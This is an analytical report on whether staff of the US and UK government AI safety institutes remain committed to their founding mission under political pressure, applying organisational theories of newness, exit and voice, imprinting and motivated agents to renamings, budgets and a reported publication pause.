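# Whether staff of new government AI safety institutes keep to their mission under political pressure

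## What AI safety institutes are and what commitment to a mission means

An AI safety institute is a small government body of technical experts who test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and report their findings to the rest of government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set one up in February 2024. Political leaders have since changed what they want from some of these bodies. American leaders have renamed their institute twice, removed a director four days into the job and told staff to stop publishing reports on the models they test. British ministers replaced "safety" in their institute's name with "security". It is harder to find out whether the people who do the testing still hold to the purpose they signed up for, because the public record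 mostly covers names, budgets and directors.

### What the institutes do

The US institute was founded as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. This report uses "the US institute" for all three. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The UK institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now the AI Security Institute. Both names are abbreviated AISI.

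*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together as technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. The institutes mainly evaluate models, using structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers try to find out whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it gives a novice an expert's knowledge of chemistry or biology, whether it can take long sequences of actions without supervision, and whether users can get round its safeguards with cleverly worded requests.

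Scale AI and the US institute built one such test together, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale ran about 30 models through it. They got roughly half the answers right, the best about two-thirds, and they mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as possibly dangerous. NIST (2026) explained, when it announced new agreements with companies in May, that developers often give the institute a version of the model with its safeguards weakened or removed for national-security tests, so that testers can see its underlying capabilities.

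The AI Security Institute tests AI models before and after companies release them. It also researches how to keep AI systems under human control, gives out more than £15 million in research grants, and briefs ministers and allied governments on what it learns.

Almost none of this work rests on a power to compel anyone. The main exception is the European Union's AI Office, which regulates the AI market as well as evaluating models. Companies work with the US institute "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has any legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Araujo and colleagues suggest that firms cooperate partly because they expect stronger rules if they refuse. An institute that cannot issue fines or withhold licences has to rely on its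 credibility to influence others, and publishing its work is one of the few ways it can earn that credibility.

These institutes' position in government leaves them exposed to the officials above them. The UK institute is directly part of a ministry. The US institute sits within a separate agency, but no statute sets out its duties, so the Commerce Secretary could announce its conversion into CAISI, "under the direction of President Trump" (NIST, 2025), without asking Congress. The US institute's line of command has also become uncertain. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by the news site The Information, described a plan for three of the institute's senior officials to report to two White House officials.

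Published figures for the US center's budget differ because they include different funds. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), gives $10 million a year, which matches what Congress appropriated for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, arrives at about $15 million by adding $5 million, one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. This difference also explains why the Associated Press puts the British budget at eight times the American one and Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million, which fits the £66 million a year that the UK institute reports. For fiscal 2027, the White House has asked Congress for $27 million.

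Terms of employment also differ. A CAISI job notice offers an appointment that the agency can extend up to four years and that may include a one-year trial period. The job ends after the trial unless the employee receives written certification that keeping them on "advances the public interest". The UK institute takes on direct employees, people on secondment from other organisations, and consultants.

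| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | November 2023, out of a taskforce announced that April |
| Parent department | Department of Commerce, through NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Legal basis | 2023 executive order, then the Commerce Secretary's decision of 2025; no statute | Ministerial decision; no statute |
| Budget | $10m appropriated for fiscal 2026; about $15m with that year's share of the loan | £66m a year |
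| Staff | About a dozen in October 2024; less than a third of the UK number in 2026 | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams |
| Contracts | Appointments extendable to four years, possible one-year trial; guest researchers | Employees, secondments, consultants; some 2024 posts for 12 to 24 months |

### What counts as commitment

Mission commitment here means an official's willingness to give something up in order to keep pursuing the purpose the body was created for. That could be money, a promotion, the job itself or just a quiet life. The definition includes sacrifice because without it, nobody can tell whether an official is committed to the purpose or just finds it convenient.

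The definition also ties commitment to the founding purpose rather than to the mandate, which is the tasks a law, executive order or minister formally gives the body at a particular time. In 2024 the US institute planned tests and research on both near-term and long-term problems of AI safety. By March 2026 NIST (2026) was listing five focus areas for it, starting with the spread of AI through the American economy and including competition with China. The current description, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, adds guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and keeps the testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The founding purpose and the present mandate therefore overlap considerably. Testing whether a model helps with bioweapons serves both, so it doesn't show which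 one a staff member would choose if they conflicted.

People easily mistake other attitudes for commitment in this sense. Loyalty to the employer is one. In 2024, as VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* recounts from anonymous sources, employees of NIST were outraged that Paul Christiano might join the new institute. Christiano is a well-known safety researcher with links to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and the staff feared for the objectivity of their agency. That was open objection at some risk to the people who made it. But what they were defending was NIST's reputation for neutral science, and they were defending it against a man whom others would count among the most mission-driven people in the field. (He got the job, and Transformer still describes him as the institute's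 head of AI safety in 2026.)

An official may also simply agree with the current mandate. A researcher who joined in 2026 to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones can work long hours and look as enthusiastic as a founder. But she is committed to the founding purpose only if she would still give something up for safety testing after her leaders had lost interest in it.

Professional pride is harder to separate from commitment to the mission, since the institutes recruit for it. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* advert of June 2026 promises freedom to follow research ideas "without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. The institute's careers page says that "mission-first owners" thrive there, but this describes the people it hopes to hire, and any applicant can claim to be one. A scientist who cares about measuring things well will resist an order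 to fake a result, but she may not mind if her minister moves her from testing for loss of human control to testing for fraud, provided the new problem is interesting and the methods are sound.

Officials may also want to keep their organisation alive. Some people quoted by the Associated Press argue that moving the US institute's officials closer to the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money, and an official might accept a narrower mandate for that reason. She may still be thoroughly committed to the mission if she does so to keep a testing team together until somebody wants its results. But if survival has become her goal, the institute can thrive for years while neglecting its purpose, and she may find the change hard to notice.

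### The official who keeps testing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the US institute to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's article on the Journal's report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the institute was to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Transformer later cited two sources confirming that the testing continued.

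A tester who comes in on the Monday after the order and runs the usual questions on the next model is doing as she was told, because the order stopped her from publishing but left the testing alone. She might also do the same work out of pride in good measurement or because she wants the institute to survive. Her work alone therefore doesn't show that she is committed to the mission. She would meet the definition of commitment if an AI company offered her a much higher salary and she declined because she thought a warning read only by the security agencies could still prevent an attack, but to an outsider her behavior would look the same as before. (IFP notes that the institute would have to pay its senior researchers more than the top of the ordinary federal scale, about $195,000, to compete with industry.)

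Her case is also difficult because the order can be judged against two readings of the institute's purpose. Secret tests still serve that purpose if it is to inform the government, but serve it badly if it is to inform the public and other researchers too. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican who wrote to the White House about the reported order, leaned toward the wider reading, arguing that open findings help later researchers and benefit the whole field. Two equally committed officials could read the founding purpose differently, and one would stay while the other resigned.

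### Exit, voice and the two kinds of staying quiet

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the usual starting point for sorting such reactions. He asked what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing things, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his scheme, is an attachment that holds people back from leaving and so gives voice a chance to work.

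Two of Hirschman's arguments apply directly to a testing institute. The first is that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses the critics it most needed. The second is that some organisations affect people even after they leave, which gives them a reason to stay. Hirschman had in mind the American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration, each persuaded that things would go worse without him. He was unimpressed by the outcome, because colleagues got used to having a doubter among them and discounted his doubts as predictable. An AI tester who resigns will still be affected by the models she was testing, so she has the same reason to stay and runs the same risk of having her doubts discounted.

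Hirschman's two actions, resigning and protesting, leave out most of what officials do on an ordinary day, so two more responses are needed. Compliance means doing as instructed. Quiet resistance means staying in the job while working against or around the instruction, for instance by delaying an unwelcome task or including a test question that the leadership would prefer nobody asked.

Both look like silence from outside, as do other responses. A silent official may have objected strongly in a private meeting, which is voice, or may be looking for another job, which is delayed exit. She may also be resisting quietly, which requires silence. Fear can keep people silent whatever they think. Two former officials who told the Associated Press about the institute's new reporting line asked for anonymity to protect staff who still work there. An employee on a one-year trial, whose future depends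 partly on "the needs and interests of the agency", also has a plain reason not to be quoted. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear less about how staff are responding to pressure as it increases.

Any of the four responses can come from officials who aren't committed to the mission. People resign for money as well as on principle, and they comply out of indifference or because they have decided that a testing team that can't speak freely is better than none.

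### What an outsider can see

Departures are the easiest thing to count, but they can make staff look more or less committed than they are. When the institute's director, Chris Fall, left in 2026 after a few months, the Commerce Department confirmed his departure to CyberScoop but gave no reason. His predecessor, Collin Burns, was pushed out, so his departure doesn't show whether he was willing to stay. Both men were leaders, and a junior tester's resignation seldom makes the news. Staff may also leave because their contracts end. A 2024 AI Safety Institute advert in Britain offered posts of 12 to 24 months, and Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advert asked recruits to the institute for at least 24 months. Someone who took a two-year post in spring 2024 would finish it in spring 2026 regardless of what ministers did.

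The volume of an institute's work is a limited guide to its commitment, because outsiders see only the published part. Transformer reports that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US institute with none. The US institute may be trying less hard. But the difference could as easily reflect its staff, which is less than a third the size of the UK's, or findings that stay secret, since the agreements of May 2026 allow testing in classified settings.

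The content of an institute's output is more informative than its volume, though leaders decide much of that content. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that observers expected the US institute to turn from safety to acceleration under President Trump, but that it kept testing models. This doesn't show that staff resisted pressure, because the plan that turned the institute into CAISI already named testing as part of its job. Work made public after June 2026 is open to the same doubt. NIST's page for the institute includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the report of the publication order. If that order was in force, it evidently allowed at least one report on a foreign competitor. Work also appears through partners, as the chemistry test did, under an agreement from February 2025. Only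 an insider could say whether any given release of that kind is routine or a way around the order.

Objections come closest to direct evidence of what staff think. A leak shows that somebody objects, but not how many colleagues agree, and the protest over Christiano shows that staff can object to something other than a weaker mandate. Objections on the record tend to come from people with less to lose. Budd, for example, could write to the White House about the publication order because he did not work for it.

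Any one of these signs is weak evidence of commitment, but several in the same person are stronger evidence. An official who resigns mid-contract, publicly blames the narrowed mandate and takes a lower-paid safety job is very likely acting out of commitment to the mission. Such cases are rare, and they include only people who left.

Knowing exactly what staff want would not settle how far their commitment determines what an institute does once its political leaders want something else. Four views on this question follow. The first is that commitment may matter little because a new institute lacks allies and legal protection. The second is that it may matter a great deal because the institute is new and its founders chose the work for its purpose. The third is that leaders may be able to leave committed staff in their posts and have the decisions made elsewhere. The fourth is that staff may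 be wrong to resist at all, if officials in a democracy owe their effort to whatever the elected government now wants.

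## The view that a young body has little to resist with

The US and UK institutes both turn three in November 2026. People who expect their staff to give way under pressure can cite the institutes' youth without knowing anything about the staff. Officials who want to keep pursuing a purpose their minister has dropped need trusted colleagues and outside allies, and both take years to acquire. Scholars developed most of the theory behind this view about half a century ago by studying dams, government departments and business firms.

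### When people start to value an organisation for itself

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished organisations from institutions. An organisation is a tool that people set up to do a job and can discard when they find a better one. It becomes an institution once the people in and around it value it for its own sake. According to AcaWiki's summary, the book's most famous line defines institutionalising as infusing something "with value beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand".

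Selznick judged whether an organisation had become an institution, rather than just a tool, by how expendable people thought it was. The US institute would still be a tool if the Commerce Department could move its testers to another office and nobody minded so long as the tests got done. If staff and outsiders fought the move because they thought something would be lost, it would already be an institution to some degree.

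The change is slow. An organisation's leaders decide whom to recruit, whose support to seek and which requests to refuse, often during a crisis, and then have to accept the consequences. After enough such choices, the organisation has what Selznick called a character, which new recruits learn as the normal way of doing things. Staff who share it can recognise an instruction that violates it without having to discuss it first. A three-year-old body has been through few crises, and some of the staff who went through them may have left when their short contracts ended.

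*Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a chapter on Selznick's idea of leadership, describes organisations as both technical and value-laden, so even a new institute has values as well as technical work. But most of those values came with the individuals who joined, and the institute may lose them when those people leave.

The 2024 protest at NIST over Paul Christiano fits this account well. The employees who objected were defending an agency that Congress founded in 1901, and they could appeal to more than a century of settled practice. The institute he was about to join was a few months old, and its staff would have had trouble saying what its character was if someone had threatened it.

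Selznick's earlier book, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), describes how a young agency may get the supporters it lacks. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Selznick found that the TVA had protected itself through co-optation (bringing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to head off threats to its stability or existence). It let the state agricultural colleges, and through them the main farmers' lobby, run much of its farm programme. This gained it local defenders for its electricity business, but the farm programme came to favour better-off farmers, and the TVA ended up opposing other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers.

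Officials at the Tennessee Valley Authority gave up part of its purpose, without being ordered to, in return for support they thought essential. An AI institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models has an obvious reason to make similar bargains, and staff used to bargaining with companies may find it easier to bargain with a minister.

### What a new body has yet to acquire

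In *Social structure and organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organisations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness, and that new types of organisation are especially at risk. Both points apply to AI safety institutes, which are new organisations of a new type.

One reason is that people in a new type of organisation have to invent their jobs. The blog post *Liability of Newness* quotes Stinchcombe as saying that this involves "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency". An evaluator of AI models whose director tells her to drop a test may not know whether dropping it is improper or just an ordinary change of priorities. A food inspector who receives an improper instruction can ask what her predecessor did the last time this happened, but the evaluator has no predecessor to ask.

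Stinchcombe also pointed out that a new organisation relies on relations among strangers, who don't yet know which colleagues keep their word, and that it has no settled ties to the people who use its services. An old firm's customers know how to deal with it and would miss it, whereas a new firm has to win customers from somebody else. A testing institute's customers are mostly other parts of government. Defence officials who have planned their work around the institute's cyber tests for ten years will complain if the tests stop, but officials who received their first report last spring probably won't.

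*Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) explains, in its survey of this literature, that young organisations also perform less reliably than older ones and find it harder to justify what they do. An institute whose tests have not yet warned of a real attack can't point to one it helped prevent when a minister asks why he should keep funding it.

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs applied similar reasoning to government offices. He argued that to get past an initial survival threshold, a new bureau must be large enough to provide useful services and old enough for its main clients to rely on it routinely. Until then its enemies can destroy it fairly easily, so its leaders look for clients and try to grow fast. Downs used "bureau" only for organisations so large that their top people know fewer than half of the members personally, and the US institute would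 have been far too small to count. He also claimed that bureaus become less likely to die as they age, which Carpenter and Lewis question in *Political Learning from Rare Events*.

Some agencies get their way against politicians, and *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) tries to explain how, using American federal departments between 1862 and 1928. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they think is right and politicians go along with it despite preferring something else. He argues that this requires officials to have their own aims, the ability to carry them out, and a good reputation among several outside groups that don't all depend on the same politicians. If farmers, newspapers, women's clubs and members of both parties all believe that an agency is good at its work, a politician who overrules it offends all of them.

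Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, is one of Carpenter's main examples. He spent more than twenty years building a coalition of state chemists, women's groups and journalists before Congress, in 1906, passed the food and drug law he wanted. An institute founded in 2023 that built support at the same pace would not be ready to resist its minister until the 2040s.

Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as the beliefs that several audiences hold about its "capacities, intentions, history, and mission". A new institute has almost no history for these audiences to judge. It can make up for that by publishing good work, but the American order to pause public reports would prevent it from doing so with any audience outside government.

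Carpenter's history also suggests that age alone does not explain an agency's autonomy. The Interior Department dates from 1849 and the Department of Agriculture from 1862, yet in his account Agriculture won autonomy while Interior largely failed to. Interior had more time to build a reputation but did not do so. An older agency has had more time to find allies, but it may not have used that time.

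### The honeymoon and the danger after it

Stinchcombe's claim implies that an organisation is in most danger on its first day and gets safer from then on. Fichman and Levinthal (1991), in *Honeymoons and the Liability of Adolescence*, argued instead that many relationships begin with a stock of assets, such as trust, money, favourable expectations and psychological commitment, that carries them through early disappointments. The risk of a break is therefore low at first. It rises as the stock runs down, peaks, and then falls for the relationships that have proved their worth. A larger stock lengthens the honeymoon, the early period of low risk. Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, had already described such a peak among German businesses and called it a liability of adolescence.

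Researchers express the difference with a hazard rate: the rate at which organisations that have survived until time *t* are closing at that moment. A common formula for a hazard that rises and then falls is the log-logistic:

h(t) = λp(λt)^(p−1) / (1 + (λt)^p)

Here λ sets the pace and p the shape of the curve. With invented values of λ = 0.25 a year and p = 2, λt is 0.25 at year 1, so the numerator is 2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125, the denominator is 1 + 0.0625, and the hazard is about 12% a year. At year 4, λt is 1 and the hazard is 0.5/2, or 25% a year. At year 12, λt is 3 and the hazard has dropped to 1.5/10, or 15% a year. The hazard eventually falls because the numerator grows in proportion to time while the denominator grows with its square.

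A bigger stock of goodwill corresponds to a smaller λ. Halving λ to 0.125 moves the peak from year 4 to year 8 and lowers it to 12.5% a year.

The same formula with p = 1 gives a hazard that falls from the start, as Stinchcombe's argument implies. With λ kept at 0.25, the two curves compare as follows:

| Years since founding | Honeymoon (p = 2) | Falling from the start (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% a year | 25% a year |
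| 1 | 12% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 15% | 6% |

Half of the organisations have closed by year 4 under both curves, so counting survivors at that point can't distinguish the two curves. But only about 6% close in their first year with the honeymoon, compared with 20% without it. At age three, the current age of the US and UK institutes, the risk of closing is 24% a year with the honeymoon, close to its peak, but has already fallen to 14% without it.

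The evidence on firms goes both ways. Mahmood, in *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, found that the log-logistic curve described the closure rates of new establishments fairly well in every industry he examined. But Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited*, found no honeymoon among 1,030 American start-ups. The hazard was 0.031 a month at the outset and had halved to 0.015 by month 40. (Elsewhere in the article they give 0.026 as the highest rate, which is still well above the peak of 0.018 that they cite from Brüderl and Schüßler's data.)

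Yang and Aldrich attribute the conflict to when researchers start counting a firm's age. Brüderl and Schüßler used firms that had registered with Munich's chamber of commerce, so their data left out founders who gave up before registering. Yang and Aldrich counted from the month in which somebody first began working on the business, so they included those early failures. By the time a minister announces a government institute, it has probably passed the stage at which most such ideas are abandoned. It is therefore more like a registered firm than a new business idea, and the honeymoon curve may suit it better.

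Neither curve was made for government bodies, though. A business usually closes because it runs out of money, whereas a new minister can close an institute on the first day in office, and its good relations with the previous minister may count against it. These studies also count only closures, so a researcher using the same method would record the US and UK institutes as survivors, however much of their purpose they had lost.

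Ruef also cautions that researchers have sometimes mistaken the effects of small size for those of youth, since young organisations are usually small. He adds that trade associations, which often start out in the offices of other organisations, go through much less upheaval at their founding. An institute inside NIST or a British ministry likewise gets its payroll, lawyers and buildings from an old organisation. But it still has to find its own allies, and the parent may not want to use up goodwill defending a newcomer.

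### From the body's prospects to what its staff will do

So far the argument has been about organisations. To reach a conclusion about the commitment of the people in them, it has to go through these steps:

1. A body a few years old has had little time to become valued for itself or to win outside supporters.
2. Political leaders can therefore close or redirect it at little cost to themselves.
3. Its staff can see this and expect resistance to fail.
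4. People who expect to fail won't give up much for the purpose, so their commitment is weak.

Selznick, Stinchcombe and Carpenter make a good case that new bodies lack protection. The inference that their staff will therefore give in to political pressure is much weaker, because researchers studying young organisations have mostly recorded which ones ended, and little about what the people inside were willing to sacrifice.

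An organisation's prospects and its employees' prospects can move in opposite directions. The sociologist Damon Phillips examined fifty years of data on Silicon Valley law firms. Young, small, specialist and low-status firms were more likely to fail, yet their junior lawyers had the best chances of promotion. Those chances improved as the firm's risk of failure rose, except in firms that were close to failing. Phillips attributes this to weak firms having less bargaining power over their staff. The few people at a small institute who can run a difficult test may have the same advantage over their director. But a law firm's partners want it to survive. A leader who wants an institute weakened may be glad to see its best testers go, in which case they have no bargaining power.

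Staff with insecure jobs can also have less to lose by resisting. An official with thirty years in a secure agency risks her career and pension when she defies a minister. A tester on a one-year trial is easier to dismiss, but dismissal would hurt her less, since the job might not last anyway and AI companies would probably pay her more.

Staff who doubt that a protest would work may care about the mission as much as those who expect it to succeed. Suppose a tester in a new institute thinks that an open protest has one chance in ten of saving a test for biological dangers, while an official in an old agency puts her chance of saving a similar test at one in two. If only the official protests, the two may still care equally about the test, because the tester would have to give up as much for a fifth of the chance of success. The institute's youth would then explain why the tester did not protest.

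The attachment Selznick described is also the wrong kind for this step of the argument. People take years to value an organisation for itself, but a researcher can care about preventing an AI catastrophe before her first day at work. Fichman and Levinthal listed psychological commitment among the assets that may be present at the start of a relationship and used up later, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern the argument depends on. Someone with little attachment to the institute might be more willing to endanger it for the sake of its purpose. She might also leave sooner, since in Hirschman's scheme loyalty discourages exit.

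Staff can also change their institute's prospects. In the start-ups Yang and Aldrich studied, founders' later actions, such as raising more money and gaining public recognition, mattered much more for survival than most initial conditions. Officials who care about a mission may spend the first years finding allies for it, and an institute with such staff will be less fragile than expected for its age.

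Despite these objections, an institute's youth is a fairly good reason to expect that its staff will struggle to resist jointly, though it is poor evidence that they don't care. Stinchcombe's point about strangers applies to staff whatever the institute's chances of survival. A tester who thinks an order is wrong has to find out whether her colleagues agree before she can organise anything, and it is risky to ask people she has known for only eight months. The problem is smaller if they already know each other. Yang and Aldrich recorded whether founders had worked together before, because they reasoned that such founders bring habits of cooperation with them. Testers who came from the same laboratory or university may do so too.

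### What to expect if the view is right

Staff of a young institute who dislike a new instruction will seldom object as a group. Complaints will come from individual employees, mostly anonymously, or from outsiders like Senator Budd. Some of those who care most will leave early, perhaps before the new mandate has taken full effect, because they have little hope of winning and no long attachment to the institute. The others will accept the mandate quickly. Job adverts, project lists and publications will follow the new wording within months, without the long delays that officials in an old agency can create through established procedure.

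The two accounts differ on when a new body should be least able to resist pressure. In Stinchcombe's account, it is weakest at its founding and grows stronger each year. In the honeymoon account, staff have some freedom at first, while leaders still think well of the new body, but lose it a few years later, when that goodwill has gone and the body hasn't yet built alliances.

Early departures would do little to support either account, but an open letter signed by most of the staff of a three-year-old institute would be strong evidence against both. The American and British institutes can also be roughly compared, because they are almost the same age. If staff at one object much more than staff at the other under similar pressure, age can't be the reason, and the difference is more likely to come from the institutes' size, funding or hiring.

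## The view that founding staff are the most committed

A new institute may have few allies but still have committed staff, because people who care a great deal about its purpose are the most likely to apply. In 2023, a researcher who mainly wanted money or a safe career had better options than a government office with no track record. If the founding staff did join because they cared about the purpose, leaders who want to narrow the work will have more trouble with them than with later hires.

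### Who joins a new bureau

Anthony Downs sorted officials into five types by what they want, first in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) and again in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). The right-hand column applies these types to a testing institute.

| Type | What the official wants | At a testing institute |
|---|---|---|
| Climber | Power, income and prestige | A researcher who wants the post on her CV before moving to an AI company |
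| Conserver | Security and convenience | A manager who avoids any test that might annoy a minister |
| Zealot | Success for a fairly narrow policy, and the power to bring it about | A tester who cares above all about loss of human control over AI |
| Advocate | Success for a broader set of policies or a whole organisation | A team leader who fights for the institute's budget, whatever it tests |
| Statesman | The good of society as a whole | An official who would close the institute if the money did more good elsewhere |

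Downs used "zealot" for people such as Billy Mitchell, who campaigned for American military air power. In his account, zealots also enjoy power for its own sake, so they aren't selfless.

*A Critical Review of Classic Comparative Bureaucracy Literature* (Campbell, 2013) reports that Downs thought either zealots or advocates dominate every bureau at first. Sometimes zealots start the bureau by promoting an idea from outside government until somebody gives them an office. Ministers and presidents created the AI institutes, but the first staff may still have been selected in a similar way, because a new office offers little of the security that conservers want. Downs also argued that a bureau needs fewer resources when its members share the same goals, and that it would rather recruit people who already agree than try to convert them.

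Kling's *Anthony Downs on Personalities within Organizations* summarises Downs's argument that fast growth then attracts climbers, and that conservers take over once growth slows. The UK institute has grown quickly, so on Downs's account it should already employ many climbers.

Zealots can also resist without leaving. Downs expected officials to distort orders as they pass them down, in favour of the policies they hold sacred. A zealot whose minister wants fewer tests for loss of control and more for cyberattacks could keep some of the old tests by classifying them as cybersecurity work. However, Downs offered all this as hypotheses derived from assumptions about what officials want, and he had not counted the zealots in new and old bureaus.

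### How the founders' outlook may outlast them

If the founders do hold strong views, their influence may outlast their employment. *Imprinting* (Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik, 2013) defines imprinting as a process in which an organisation or person goes through a short period of unusual openness to influence, takes on features of its surroundings, and keeps them after the surroundings have changed. The AI institutes took shape in 2023, when governments were newly worried about catastrophic risks, and their first staff chose which dangers to test for and whom to hire next. Those choices could still guide the work under a minister who doesn't share the worry.

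De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, in *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, studied a social venture whose founders left soon after setting it up, to see how the features they gave it carried forward. An institute whose founders hold short contracts is in a similar position. But researchers still know little about how founders imprint an organization, as Becker (2025) acknowledges in *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting*. Staff may also keep the founders' practices without being committed to them. A tester may run the founders' tests because they are the ones on the computer, and drop them as soon as keeping them causes her any trouble.

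In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote that an agency has a sense of mission when its managers and front-line staff share a view of its central task and warmly endorse it. He thought strong founders often created this by shaping the first generation of staff, as Gifford Pinchot did at the US Forest Service. Managers of such an agency need fewer rules and rewards to get the work done. For a minister, the drawback is that staff tend to neglect tasks they see as outside the mission. An institute founded to test for catastrophic risks might do a poor job of promoting American standards abroad, even if no one intended to disobey.

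### Motives from outside the office

Some officials bring their motivation from outside. James Perry and Lois Wise (1990) introduced the idea of public service motivation. According to *Unanswered Questions about Public Service Motivation* (Wright and Grant, 2010), they meant a tendency to act on motives found mainly or only in public bodies. They included rational motives, such as enjoying a part in making policy, and emotional ones, such as a conviction that a programme matters, as well as a sense of duty to the public and loyalty to the government.

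That last motive complicates the case for committed founders. An official with strong public service motivation may accept lower pay to work at an institute and then obey an order to narrow its work because she thinks a loyal public servant should. Wright and Grant add that researchers have not settled where the motivation comes from. If working in government produces it, long-serving officials should have more of it than newcomers, and the founding staff of an AI institute would have had little time to acquire it.

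Professional loyalty could make staff more independent of their minister. Wilson defined professionals partly as people whose rewards include the respect of others with the same training, which an employer can't easily give or withhold. A tester who wants the respect of other AI researchers has a reason to refuse to weaken a test, because they would recognise the weakened test as bad work. But AI safety has no licensing body or agreed code of conduct, and many of the researchers whose respect she wants work for the companies whose models she tests.

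### Working for less on a shared mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models employees who care about their employer's purpose. An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it lowers her payoff by e²/2. Since the employer can't observe effort, it pays a low fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A motivated worker also gains θ from the success itself, and θ is larger when the employer's mission matches her own.

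An employee with motivation θ and bonus b chooses the effort e that maximises e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. A unit of motivation therefore raises effort as much as a unit of bonus does, but the employer doesn't have to pay for the motivation.

If success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, and she has no good outside offer, the employer does best with a bonus of (π − θ)/2, or no bonus if θ exceeds π. With invented values of π = 0.5 and θ = 0.3, the bonus is 0.1 and her effort is 0.4. Suppose a new minister changes the mission and θ falls to 0.1. If the bonus stays at 0.1, her effort halves to 0.2. If the minister raises the bonus to its new best level, 0.2, her effort recovers only to 0.3.

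AI testers usually have good outside offers, which changes the calculation. If the outside offer is worth u to the worker and the fixed wage is zero for simplicity, then once u is high enough to matter, the employer has to pay a bonus of √(2u) − θ to keep her. With u = 0.125 the square root is 0.5, so the bonus is 0.2 when the mission matches (θ = 0.3) and 0.4 when it doesn't (θ = 0.1). She works equally hard in both cases, but the government has to double her bonus to keep her after the mission changes, so an institute that can't raise pay will lose her.

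Ministers have a financial reason to compromise with staff over the mission. In one example, Besley and Ghatak show that an employer who can commit to a mission in advance should choose one halfway between its own ideal and the worker's, because the worker's extra motivation lets it pay smaller bonuses.

Besley and Ghatak expect the damage from a change of mission to fade as the agency hires people who like the new one. They also cite Wilson's advice that leaders who want to change an organisation can get it to recruit professionals who share their values. An institute could thus be as motivated six years after its founding as at the start, but with new staff who prefer a different mission. By the definition used here, it would have lost its mission commitment. Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see which mission each worker prefers. In practice, an applicant who wants to bring back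 the old mission has good reason to sound enthusiastic about the new one.

### Why a zealot needs discretion

Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, drop that assumption and ask when officials who care about policy will stay in government and become good at their jobs. Their model is a game between a legislature and an official:

1. The legislature decides how much discretion to give the official, meaning how far she may move policy from the legislature's own preferred position. Her ideal policy differs from the legislature's.
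2. The official is either a zealot, who cares about policy, or a slacker, who cares only about pay. She knows which she is, but the legislature does not.
3. She decides whether to acquire expertise, at a cost. An expert can foresee the random events that will affect the outcome and adjust policy to allow for them.
4. She sets policy, then either tries to stay for a second period or takes a better-paid job elsewhere.
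5. If she stays, the legislature sets her discretion again, knowing whether she became an expert. If she leaves, a newcomer takes her place.

Slackers never acquire expertise, and they always leave, because outside pay is higher. An expert zealot stays if she prefers the policy she would make to the one her replacement would probably make by enough to outweigh the higher pay outside government.

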